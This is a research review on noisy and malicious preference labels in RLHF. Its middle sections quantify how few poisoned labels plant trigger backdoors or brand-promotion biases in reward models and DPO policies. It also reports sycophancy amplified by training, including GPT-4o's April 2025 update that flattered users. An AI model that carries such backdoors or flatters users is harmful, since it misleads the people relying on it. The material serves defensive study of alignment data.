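Real errors probably cluster on hard cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts typically cause more disagreement. If annotators guess when they are unsure, the result should resemble Gao and colleagues' experiment, and more labels will help. If most of them fall back on the same rule, such as picking the more confident answer, the majority can be wrong on those pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports faster declines where the chance of a flip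 depended on features such as length, which also suggests that the flip rate alone is not enough to predict the damage.

### A threshold from simulated raters

Sprejer and colleagues corrupted a share of the annotators in an experiment with 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback. A language model rated the responses from 0 to 10 while playing one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each example, the researchers picked one persona at random and treated its rating as the truth.

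Ten other language-model judges scored the same responses, each on a single quality such as truthfulness or clarity. A small model, which the researchers call an aggregator, then learned to predict the persona's rating from the ten scores. With uncorrupted personas, the better of two versions explained 58% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.578). The researchers then replaced a growing share of the personas with corrupted ones:

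| Type of corrupted rater | What the rater does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds random variation of ±3 points to each rating | R² still above 0.50 with 30% of raters corrupted |
| Systematic bias | Rates up to 2 points too high or too low | R² below 0.40 with 50% corrupted |
| Scale compression | Squeezes ratings from 0–10 into 2–8 | R² below 0.40 with 50% corrupted, after the steepest decline |

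According to a figure caption in the paper, performance is stable under random noise until 15% of raters are corrupted, and reasonable overall up to 20%. The 20% figure is the study's closest equivalent to a general threshold, but the paper gives no criterion for "reasonable".

The aggregator's performance fell much less when the researchers distorted the ten judges' scores than when they distorted the personas' ratings. With distorted scores, a plain average of the judges lost up to 40% of its R², while the aggregator stayed fairly stable because it could learn each judge's distortion by comparing the scores with the ratings. When the ratings themselves are distorted, the aggregator has nothing to compare them with, and neither does a reward model trained on biased labels.

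The thresholds don't carry over to reward models that learn from pairs, because R² penalises predictions that are too high or too low even when they put every response in the right order. Suppose half of the raters add 2 points to every rating, so the aggregator learns to predict ratings one point too high. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, R² drops by 0.25, from 0.58 to 0.33, though the ranking stays the same.

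Shifting all of a rater's scores by a constant, or compressing them evenly, doesn't change how that rater ranks the responses, so preference labels made from one person's unrounded ratings would stay the same. Random noise did the least damage to the aggregator but would do the most to a reward model, because it can reverse preferences. If the errors were spread evenly between −3 and +3, a rater would reverse 22% of the pairs whose true ratings differ by two points.

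None of the three corrupted raters favored a feature such as length, so the experiment doesn't test the tipping point derived above. The ratings also came from language models, and the aggregator received ten numbers per response instead of the text. The 20% figure applies to this system and is not an estimate of how many biased people a reward model can tolerate.

### How training amplifies a learned bias

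A small bias in the reward model can become a large one in the policy. When developers train a policy by reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their reward scores. A smaller β therefore makes the same score difference change the odds more.

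Take two equally good responses that the starting policy produces equally often. A share b of annotators always picks the longer one, and the rest are evenly divided. The odds in the labels are then (1 + b)/(1 − b) in favour of the longer response, and after training the policy's odds are

((1 + b)/(1 − b))^(1/β)

| Biased annotators | Labels for the longer response | Policy's share of longer responses, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
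|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' split, and at lower values it exaggerates it. With β = 0.1, a bias shared by 5% of annotators is enough to make nearly three quarters of the policy's responses the longer kind. The 53–47 split in the strain example would become 77–23. Careless annotators leave the labels evenly split on such pairs, so training has no preference to amplify. These figures assume that the reward model fits the labels exactly and that training reaches its ideal end point, which real training only approximates.

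Ferrara and colleagues found that training strongly amplified biases they had planted in preference data. They signed UltraFeedback responses with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators biased toward certain names. The annotators' average bias was about one point, so a typical annotator choosing between otherwise equal responses would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The policy used the two kinds of name equally often before DPO training on these labels, and used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterward.

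Training can also amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that light optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic if responses that agree with a user's false belief score higher, on average, than responses that correct it. Under heavier optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can have this effect even if the average favours correction. Training has little to amplify if the starting policy almost never agrees with false beliefs.

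The paper traces the difference in scores to the pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because only those pairs compare the two behaviours. The bias depends on the average log-odds in favour of agreement across these pairs. Annotators can therefore prefer agreement on most of them without creating a bias toward it, if they overwhelmingly reject it on a few.

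To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection strengthened the reward model's existing tendency, making the policy more sycophantic on those prompts as N increased and less sycophantic on the others.

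This experiment supports the account of amplification better than the claim that annotators are the source, because it started from finished reward models. The link to annotators rests on a proof that assumes unlimited data and on earlier research in which people tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. That link should be treated with caution, since participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose flattering responses only about half the time.

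Those participants judged replies to opinions that the researchers had generated. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may hold the mistaken belief.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users rate replies to their own prompts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, trained partly with a new reward signal based on those ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

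OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that the new signal probably amplified the shift. Together with other changes in the update, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

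OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed. Changes to the model's memory and to the freshness of its data may also have contributed. The episode involved ratings from the public instead of pairwise labels from hired annotators, so it doesn't establish a threshold for the share of biased people. It does fit the theory in one respect, since a signal that OpenAI describes as often useful can still consistently favor agreement, and training can exploit that bias.

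OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small group of users, people seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence that the model was sound, because users who enjoy being agreed with would favour agreement in the trial just as they had in the training data. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

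## How few labels does a malicious annotator need?

Making a reward model worse in general takes a large share of the labels, but an attacker needs far fewer to make it wrong about one company, topic or odd phrase, because hardly any other labels in the dataset bear on that case. In the best-known experiment, an attacker who controlled 0.5% of the labels could make a reward model rank most pairs wrongly when the prompt contained a chosen word. The attacker needed about ten times as many labels to get the same behaviour into the policy.

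### Why a narrow target is cheap

Suppose honest annotators pick the better response with probability p, and an attacker always picks the worse one. The attacker has to cancel the honest majority only on the pairs that concern the target. If those pairs make up a share s of the honest labels, the majority on them turns wrong once the poison rate, the attacker's share of the whole dataset, exceeds

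(2p − 1)s / (1 + (2p − 1)s)

The table applies this to honest annotators who are right 80% of the time.

| Target | Share of honest labels that concern it (s) | Poison rate needed | Bad labels needed per 100,000 honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 100% | 37.5% | 60,000 |
| A common topic | 10% | 5.7% | 6,000 |
| A rare topic | 1% | 0.6% | 600 |
| One company | 0.1% | 0.06% | 60 |
| A phrase nobody else uses | 0% | Any | 1, in principle |

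Security researchers call the last case a backdoor, and they call the phrase that activates it a trigger. The attacker's labels are the only ones on prompts that contain the trigger, so they are always the majority there.

In practice, one malicious label is not enough. A prompt with a trigger looks much like thousands of prompts without one, and the reward model learns from the honest labels on those to score good responses higher. The attacker needs enough examples for the model to learn that the trigger is an exception.

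### Half a percent for the reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how many examples that takes. They used the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 conversations, and reward models built on Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the poisoned conversations, the prompt contained a trigger and the label favoured the more harmful response. At the lowest rate they tested there were 212 of these, or 0.5% of the data. (One passage in the paper has 0.05%, which is a slip.)

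| Poison rate | 7 billion, ordinary prompts | 7 billion, triggered prompts | 13 billion, ordinary prompts | 13 billion, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

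Poisoning 212 conversations, a rate of 0.5%, cut the two models' average accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. The lowest accuracy an attacker could expect is about 25%, because a model that reversed all of its rankings would get right only the pairs it used to get wrong. The 0.5% rate therefore took the models about 60% of the way to a complete reversal, and a 5% rate took them nearly all the way.

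Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed, even at 10%, so a developer whose test set doesn't contain the trigger would see nothing wrong. Flipping the same 0.5% of labels at random would also go unnoticed, but it would do no real harm because it would shrink the honest majority's lead by only 1%.

An attacker can also poison a dataset without an artificial trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured responses mentioning a chosen company, organisation or group in a positive or negative light. They added 3,500 such pairs to SHP, which has 349,000 pairs drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, which has 44,000. They then measured how often a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the attacker's kind of response above the one people had originally preferred.

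| Dataset | Poison rate | Attacker's aim | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 4.6% | Positive mentions | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 4.6% | Negative mentions | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP | 1% | Positive mentions | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP | 1% | Negative mentions | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy on the original test pairs again stayed the same. The SHP results look more impressive than they are, because the clean model already favoured the attacker's responses about two thirds of the time. A language model had written those responses, and they may have read better than Reddit comments.

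### Why the policy is harder to corrupt

When Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, the backdoor appeared only at a poison rate of about 5%, for both model sizes. A rate of 3% was enough if the attacker kept to a single topic, but the effect then hardly spread to other topics. A rate of 3% was also enough if reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts instead of one, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%.

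If the policy almost never writes a harmful response, even to a triggered prompt, the reward model has little to reward. More poisoned examples help the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings. They also put more triggered prompts into reinforcement learning, because the experiment used the same prompts there as in reward model training. If a developer used separate prompts for reinforcement learning, the attacker would lose this second advantage, and 5% poisoning might be too little.

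Baumgärtner and colleagues had their 11-billion-parameter policy write 32 responses to each prompt, then trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds, the mentions the attacker wanted had become more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of the top-scored responses. By this criterion, 18 of 24 attacks worked. In ten of the twelve attacks that aimed for positive mentions, the policy produced them in response to at least 95% of the test prompts, relevant or not. In five of the six failed attacks, the rate of wanted mentions stayed at 3% or below.

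With one exception, an attack worked only if the reward model favoured the attacker's responses at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the starting policy already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses. At 5.3%, the chance that at least one of 32 responses contains the mention is about 82%. If the policy produced it once in a thousand responses, the chance would be 3%, and there would rarely be such a response for the reward model to select.

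The researchers also included the attacker's responses in the examples that the starting policy learned to imitate, at rates of 2.3% for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. An annotator would not normally be able to do this. An attacker with access to only the preference data would have started from a policy that produced the desired mentions less often.

### Attacks on DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used the same harmlessness data to test poisoning attacks on DPO, which has no separate reward model. They had to poison 4% to 5% of the data to install a backdoor when they chose pairs at random, about as much as with reinforcement learning. They concluded that 0.5% was enough if they chose the pairs with the most influence on training.

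That conclusion depends on how long training lasts. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful a Llama 2 policy's responses to triggered prompts were.

| Poison rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Influential pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Influential pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
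| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After two passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs had almost no effect, however the pairs were chosen. After five passes, poisoning the most influential 0.5% did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. On another model, Mistral, poisoning 0.5% had only about a quarter of the effect of poisoning 4%, as measured by a clean reward model after five passes.

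The influential pairs for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker would need to know which model the developer was going to train. Annotators seldom choose which pairs they judge, so the rates for random pairs are the better guide to what a malicious annotator could do.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make a policy harmful on every prompt, with no trigger. They had to flip the labels on 25% of the data if they chose influential pairs, and 50% if they chose at random, which is also the theoretical breaking point for random flips.

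Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, trained 22 language models by DPO on HH-RLHF with 3% of the pairs poisoned. The attacker wanted the trained model to mention a company or a political subject when a trigger was present. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points at half a billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, while in the Yi-1.5 family the larger model was slightly more resistant. Changing only the trigger raised the effect on one Llama 3 model from 5 points to 97. The effect of 3% poisoning varies too much for that rate to be called either safe or dangerous.

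They also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises roughly linearly with it, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by roughly the same factor. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the target "Tesla", that factor is about four. The fitted frequency is 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a rate of 0.5%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%.

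In Fu and colleagues' curve for this target, the first half a percent of poison adds almost nothing. This suggests that a minimal amount of poison does not alter the model substantially here, contrary to their general conclusion. The curve also can't hold at high poison rates, because for the same model and the target "Trump" it passes 100% before the rate reaches 3%.

Two papers from October 2026 give conflicting evidence. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with DPO to speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up, poisoning a large share of the pairs (10%). The trained policies gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the rejected one on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but they spoke negatively about AI on only 30% and 7% of new prompts, up from 1% before training.

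This is probably because DPO compares two given responses, so a policy can come to favour one while remaining unlikely to write either. Memorisation may also explain part of the gap, since the researchers measured the preference on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts. They ran each setting once, so the difference between 30% and 7% could be partly chance. When they had models imitate poisoned examples without preference pairs, attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time at poison rates of 2% to 10%.

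By contrast, *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) reached success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the pairs poisoned. The attack targeted models that take images as well as text, and it altered the training images too slightly for people to notice. Every preference label in the data was correct, so re-checking the labels would have found nothing. But the attacker needs access to the starting model's weights and a way to supply images, so someone who only picks between responses could not carry it out.

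### How far the number of flips can fall

An attacker who can't write prompts or responses can still flip labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few flips would produce a given reward model. Their theory is exact for a model that scores a response as a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights.

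The number of features matters because such a model uses very little of the information in the labels. If the model's only feature is length, the labels affect its weight only through the total number of words in the chosen responses minus the total in the rejected ones. Flipping the label on a pair whose responses differ by 5 words changes this difference by 10. Flipping the label on a pair that differs by 500 words changes it by 1,000, as much as 100 flips of the first kind.

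A real reward model has thousands of features, and the attacker's flips have to produce the right total for every one of them. If the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many different sets of flips give the same totals, and the attacker can use the smallest set. If it has fewer pairs than features, there is generally no smaller set that gives the same totals. More features therefore make a reward model harder to attack, at least while the features stay fixed.

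To test this, Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a policy's responses longer. They calculated a version that needed fewer flips for three language models, which had 3,072 to 5,120 features, and trained the models with DPO.

| Dataset | Pairs | Pairs per feature | Flips needed in place of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 31 to 52 | 3.5% to 4.0% |
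| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 14 to 24 | 4.3% to 4.6% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | Below 1 in training | 5% (no saving) |

The pattern fits the theory, even though DPO changed the models' features during training. But on HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flipped labels also had a weaker effect. In the smallest model, the original set of flips lengthened responses by 55%, while the reduced set lengthened them by 27%. The reduced attack therefore used 30% fewer labels partly because it achieved less.

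The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the whole dataset and can flip any label in it. A single annotator sees only their own pairs and would save less. The unimproved attack may worry a developer more. Flipping 5% of the labels, without adding a trigger or new text, made responses 25% to 163% longer, depending on the model and dataset.

### Does a larger dataset dilute the attack?

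If honest annotators also encounter the attacker's target, a larger dataset contains proportionally more labels that contradict the attacker, so the number of bad labels needed grows with the dataset and the required share stays the same. If the attacker uses a trigger that nobody else uses, additional honest labels don't contradict the bad ones. The number of bad labels needed should then grow slowly or not at all, so the required share falls as the dataset grows.

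The experiments on preference data don't settle whether the number of poisoned labels matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more, because two passes of reinforcement learning at a poison rate of 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes exposed the policy to more triggered prompts. But the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and the dataset's size never changed.

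The results from *Best-of-Venom* suggest the opposite. SHP is eight times as large as the portion of HH-RLHF used in that study, but the researchers added less than twice as many poisoned pairs to it. Even so, the poisoned reward models favoured the attacker's responses 90% of the time for SHP and 88% for HH-RLHF. The comparison is imperfect because SHP's reward model already tended to favour those responses before poisoning.

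In theory, large datasets give the attacker some advantage. In simulations by Kusaka and colleagues, the attacker could manage with fewer flipped labels once there were about five times as many pairs as features, and the reduction grew with the dataset when the flip rate stayed the same. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower limits on how many pairs an attacker must add to force a particular policy on a developer. The limits depend on the size of the existing dataset and on how far the attacker's policy is from the starting one. The further away it is, the more strongly DPO tends to keep the policy near its starting point, compared with reinforcement learning.

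Doubling a dataset is therefore a reasonable defence against an annotator who wants to make the reward model worse in general, but a poor defence against one who wants it to respond to a secret trigger.

### From labels to people

If all annotators judge the same number of pairs and malicious ones falsify every label, a poison rate of 0.5% means one annotator in 200 is malicious, and 5% means one in 20. But few projects have 200 annotators, and the busiest annotators can each supply about 4% of the data, as in HH-RLHF, or 10%, as in *WebGPT*. The table shows what share of their own labels these busy annotators would have to falsify.

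| Poison rate | Malicious annotators among 200 with equal workloads | One person who supplies 4% of the data | One person who supplies 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 12.5% of their labels | 5% of their labels |
| 1% | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3% | 6 | 75% | 30% |
| 5% | 10 | Two people needed | 50% |
| 25% | 50 | Seven people needed | Three people needed |

A prolific annotator could corrupt a reward model by labelling dishonestly one time in 20. To corrupt a policy at the 5% rate, that person would have to label dishonestly half the time.

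The row that applies depends on what annotators are allowed to write. For HH-RLHF, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses, so a malicious annotator could have planted a trigger in the prompt. If the developer supplies the prompts, the annotator has to target a topic that already occurs in the data instead, where honest labels partly counteract the malicious ones. People who contribute to public datasets can carry out the attacks that add new responses, but annotators who only choose between A and B can't.

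Having several people judge each pair changes how many wrong labels a malicious annotator can cause. Suppose three annotators vote on every pair, and a malicious one supplies 0.5% of all the votes. That person votes on 1.5% of the pairs and gets the wrong verdict whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake. If honest annotators are wrong 5% of the time, this happens on about 10% of those pairs, so the attacker contributes to a wrong verdict on 0.15% of the dataset. If they are wrong 20% of the time, it happens on 36% of those pairs, or 0.54% of the dataset. At that error rate, voting gives no protection, because the attacker votes on three times as many pairs as they would with one label per pair, which makes up for the times they are outvoted.

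## Can unreliable annotators be identified and removed?

Developers can check annotators by including questions with known answers, asking the same question twice, or comparing their choices with other annotators'. They can also tie pay to the results. These checks catch people who guess, but they are much less effective against annotators who are consistently biased or who lie about only one topic.

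### What each check catches

| Check | Who tends to fail | Who tends to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | Guessers and people who reverse every label | People with a bias the questions don't test, and attackers who lie about one topic |
| Repeated questions | Guessers | Anyone consistent, including biased annotators and people who reverse every label |
| Agreement with others | Guessers, people who reverse every label, and honest people with unusual tastes | People with a widely shared bias, and attackers who lie about one topic |

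Small design choices change these results. Someone who always clicks the response on the left looks consistent if a repeated pair appears in the same order, but contradicts themselves every time if the developer swaps the sides. An annotator who always picks the longer response scores 100% on known-answer questions if the longer response is always correct, but only 50%, the same as random guessing, if it is correct half the time. Developers can design checks to expose a bias only if they have thought of it.

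*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for known-answer questions. Attentive people should be nearly certain of the answer, and the questions should look like ordinary ones so that annotators can't save their effort for them. In paid experiments on Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which insert an instruction in the text to check that annotators are reading it.

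### How many questions it takes

Suppose an annotator who guesses gets 50% of the test questions with known answers right, and an attentive annotator gets 75% right. The developer sets a pass mark and removes everyone who scores below it.

| Questions | Pass mark | Guessers who pass | Attentive annotators who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 22% |
| 20 | 13 | 13% | 10% |
| 40 | 26 | 4% | 5% |
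| 100 | 63 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

If 20 of 200 annotators are guessing, the 20-question test removes about 17 guessers and 18 attentive people. The 40-question test removes 19 guessers and 10 attentive people.

Easier questions separate guessers from attentive annotators much better. If attentive annotators get 95% of them right, a ten-question test with a pass mark of 8 lets through 5% of guessers and fails only 1% of attentive annotators.

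The other checks need more questions because attentive people score lower on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The expected scores are then

agreement with an expert = (1 + cη)/2

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

where c measures how closely the annotator's preferences match the expert's, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. If the annotator and the expert each side with the popular choice on 75% of pairs, c is 0.25 and a careful annotator agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time. For repeated questions, the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provide a rough guide, since they repeated 68% of their choices after three days. A developer who wants to misjudge only about 5% of guessers and 5% of careful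 annotators would need roughly this many questions:

| Check | Careful annotator's score | Questions needed per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers, very clear | 95% | 10 |
| Known answers, typical difficulty | 75% | 40 |
| Repeated questions | 68% | 80 |
| Comparison with an expert | 62.5% | 170 |

People who guess on only some pairs are harder to spot. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well an ideal test could do if it knew how the whole population would split on each pair. On three of four datasets, experts would still need to check 100 to 500 of each annotator's labels, because people's preferences on most pairs were close to evenly split. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so experts would have to redo a large part of the work. They point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to annotate instead. They recommend asking annotators some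 questions more than once, which works better whenever people agree with themselves more than with an expert.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. However, if attentive people give the same answer only 68% of the time, a test that requires at least 12 matches in 20 repeats would pass 25% of guessers and fail 16% of attentive people. Failing such a test is a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but it is weak evidence for dismissing them.

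### Paying for careful work

A company can use pay to prevent carelessness, either by offering a bonus to annotators who pass a check or by raising pay steadily with their score. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare how far each scheme falls short of the ideal case, in which the company could observe quality directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the shortfall by a little more than half under the bonus and by three quarters under rising pay. No other contract improves on the 1/n rate. These results assume that annotators can choose any level of effort, dislike risk and find each extra bit of care harder than the last.

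A bonus should motivate careless annotators, because care takes time. It does little to correct a bias that annotators don't know they have, or to deter an attacker who isn't motivated by pay. It can also do harm if it depends on agreement with others, because an honest annotator with unusual tastes would earn more by predicting the majority's choice than by reporting their own.

### Estimating reliability and labels together

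Developers can also estimate reliability from ordinary labels, without special questions, if several people judge each pair. Most methods for this descend from one that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It addresses a circular problem: the correct labels would show who is reliable, and knowing who is reliable would help to find the correct labels. The method alternates between the two:

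1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 45. Ben disagrees with the other two on 21, Cleo on another 21, and Ana on the remaining 13. Ana therefore matches the majority on 87% of pairs, and Ben and Cleo each match it on 79%.

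On the 13 pairs where Ana disagrees with Ben and Cleo, her vote multiplies the odds of her answer by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. Ben's and Cleo's votes each multiply the odds of the other answer by 0.79/0.21, or 3.8, for a combined factor of 14.2. The odds still favour the majority by 14.2 to 6.7, which gives it a 68% chance of being right. The remaining 32% chance that Ana is right lowers Ben's and Cleo's estimated accuracy in the next round. After more rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for Ana and 70% each for Ben and Cleo, and the odds on these pairs become 9 to 5.4 in Ana's favour.

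| Who disagrees | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Ben | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Cleo | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Ana | 13 | 68% | 38% |

If the final estimates are correct, the method gets 90 of the 100 labels right, compared with about 87 for a majority vote. The full version also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can model an annotator who calls too many pairs a tie.

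The developer doesn't have to remove anyone, because a guesser's vote leaves the odds unchanged. Even someone who reverses every label becomes useful, because the method learns to flip that person's votes. But this works only if there are enough reliable annotators to get the first round mostly right.

The method also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo both always picked the longer response, they would agree on every pair. The method would rate them as perfect and count Ana as wrong whenever she disagreed with them. It also needs several labels for each pair, but many preference datasets have only one.

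### Recent versions for preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference labels that can favor the first response, favor the second or mark a tie. Its version, RGPO, drops the pairs it classifies as ties and weights each remaining pair in training by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable annotators split 3–2, the pair gets a weight of 0.51. If they are unanimous, it gets 0.88.

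RGPO was tested on MultiPref, whose labels come from 227 annotators. The table shows results for DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In both benchmarks, a language model compares the policy's answers with a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every annotator | 35.6% | 43.7% |
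| Same, without the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without consensus weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement disappears without the reliability estimates. But RGPO also classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, so part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs rather than discounting bad annotators.

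The reliability scores are a poor basis for dismissing annotators. The average score was 0.65, where guessing among three answers would score 0.33. Most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a developer who removed the lowest scorers would mainly remove people who had labelled few pairs. Huang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. Those gains are therefore hard to attribute to identifying unreliable individuals.

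Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, propose a method, RPO, that works with one label per pair because it treats the policy in training as a second opinion. If an annotator has an estimated reliability of η, and the policy gives the recorded choice a probability p of being the better one, the chance that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and the policy gives both choices equal probability, the annotator's label has a 90% chance of being correct. This chance, w, falls to 32% if the policy gives the recorded choice only a 5% probability, and training then pushes mostly against the label. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their labels.

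RPO improved the win rates of four training methods on two models, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. The 7.0-point gain came with a starting value of 0.9 for reliability, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

These experiments didn't test whether RPO can identify bad annotators, because the datasets had no annotator identities and Cao and colleagues treated all labels as one person's. They tested that separately, using a policy with half a billion parameters and simulating one or two annotators by adding random errors to copies of UltraFeedback. RPO's reliability estimates closely tracked the true values, which they defined by agreement with GPT-4o. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true reliability if the policy's probabilities already match people's real preferences. A policy that has learned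 a bias from its annotators doesn't meet that condition, and its probabilities would tend to agree with their mistakes.

### When users label their own conversations

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their prompts, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. OpenAI can't plant questions with known answers in their conversations or ask them to judge the same pair again, and usually nobody else judges that pair.

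Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose a fully attentive user picks the stronger model with probability μ = 74%. Over 50 choices, that user would pick it about 37 times and a guesser about 25 times. A cutoff of 32 would misclassify fewer than 5% of either group. Cai and Li estimate all users' attentiveness together, using an alternating procedure like Dawid and Skene's.

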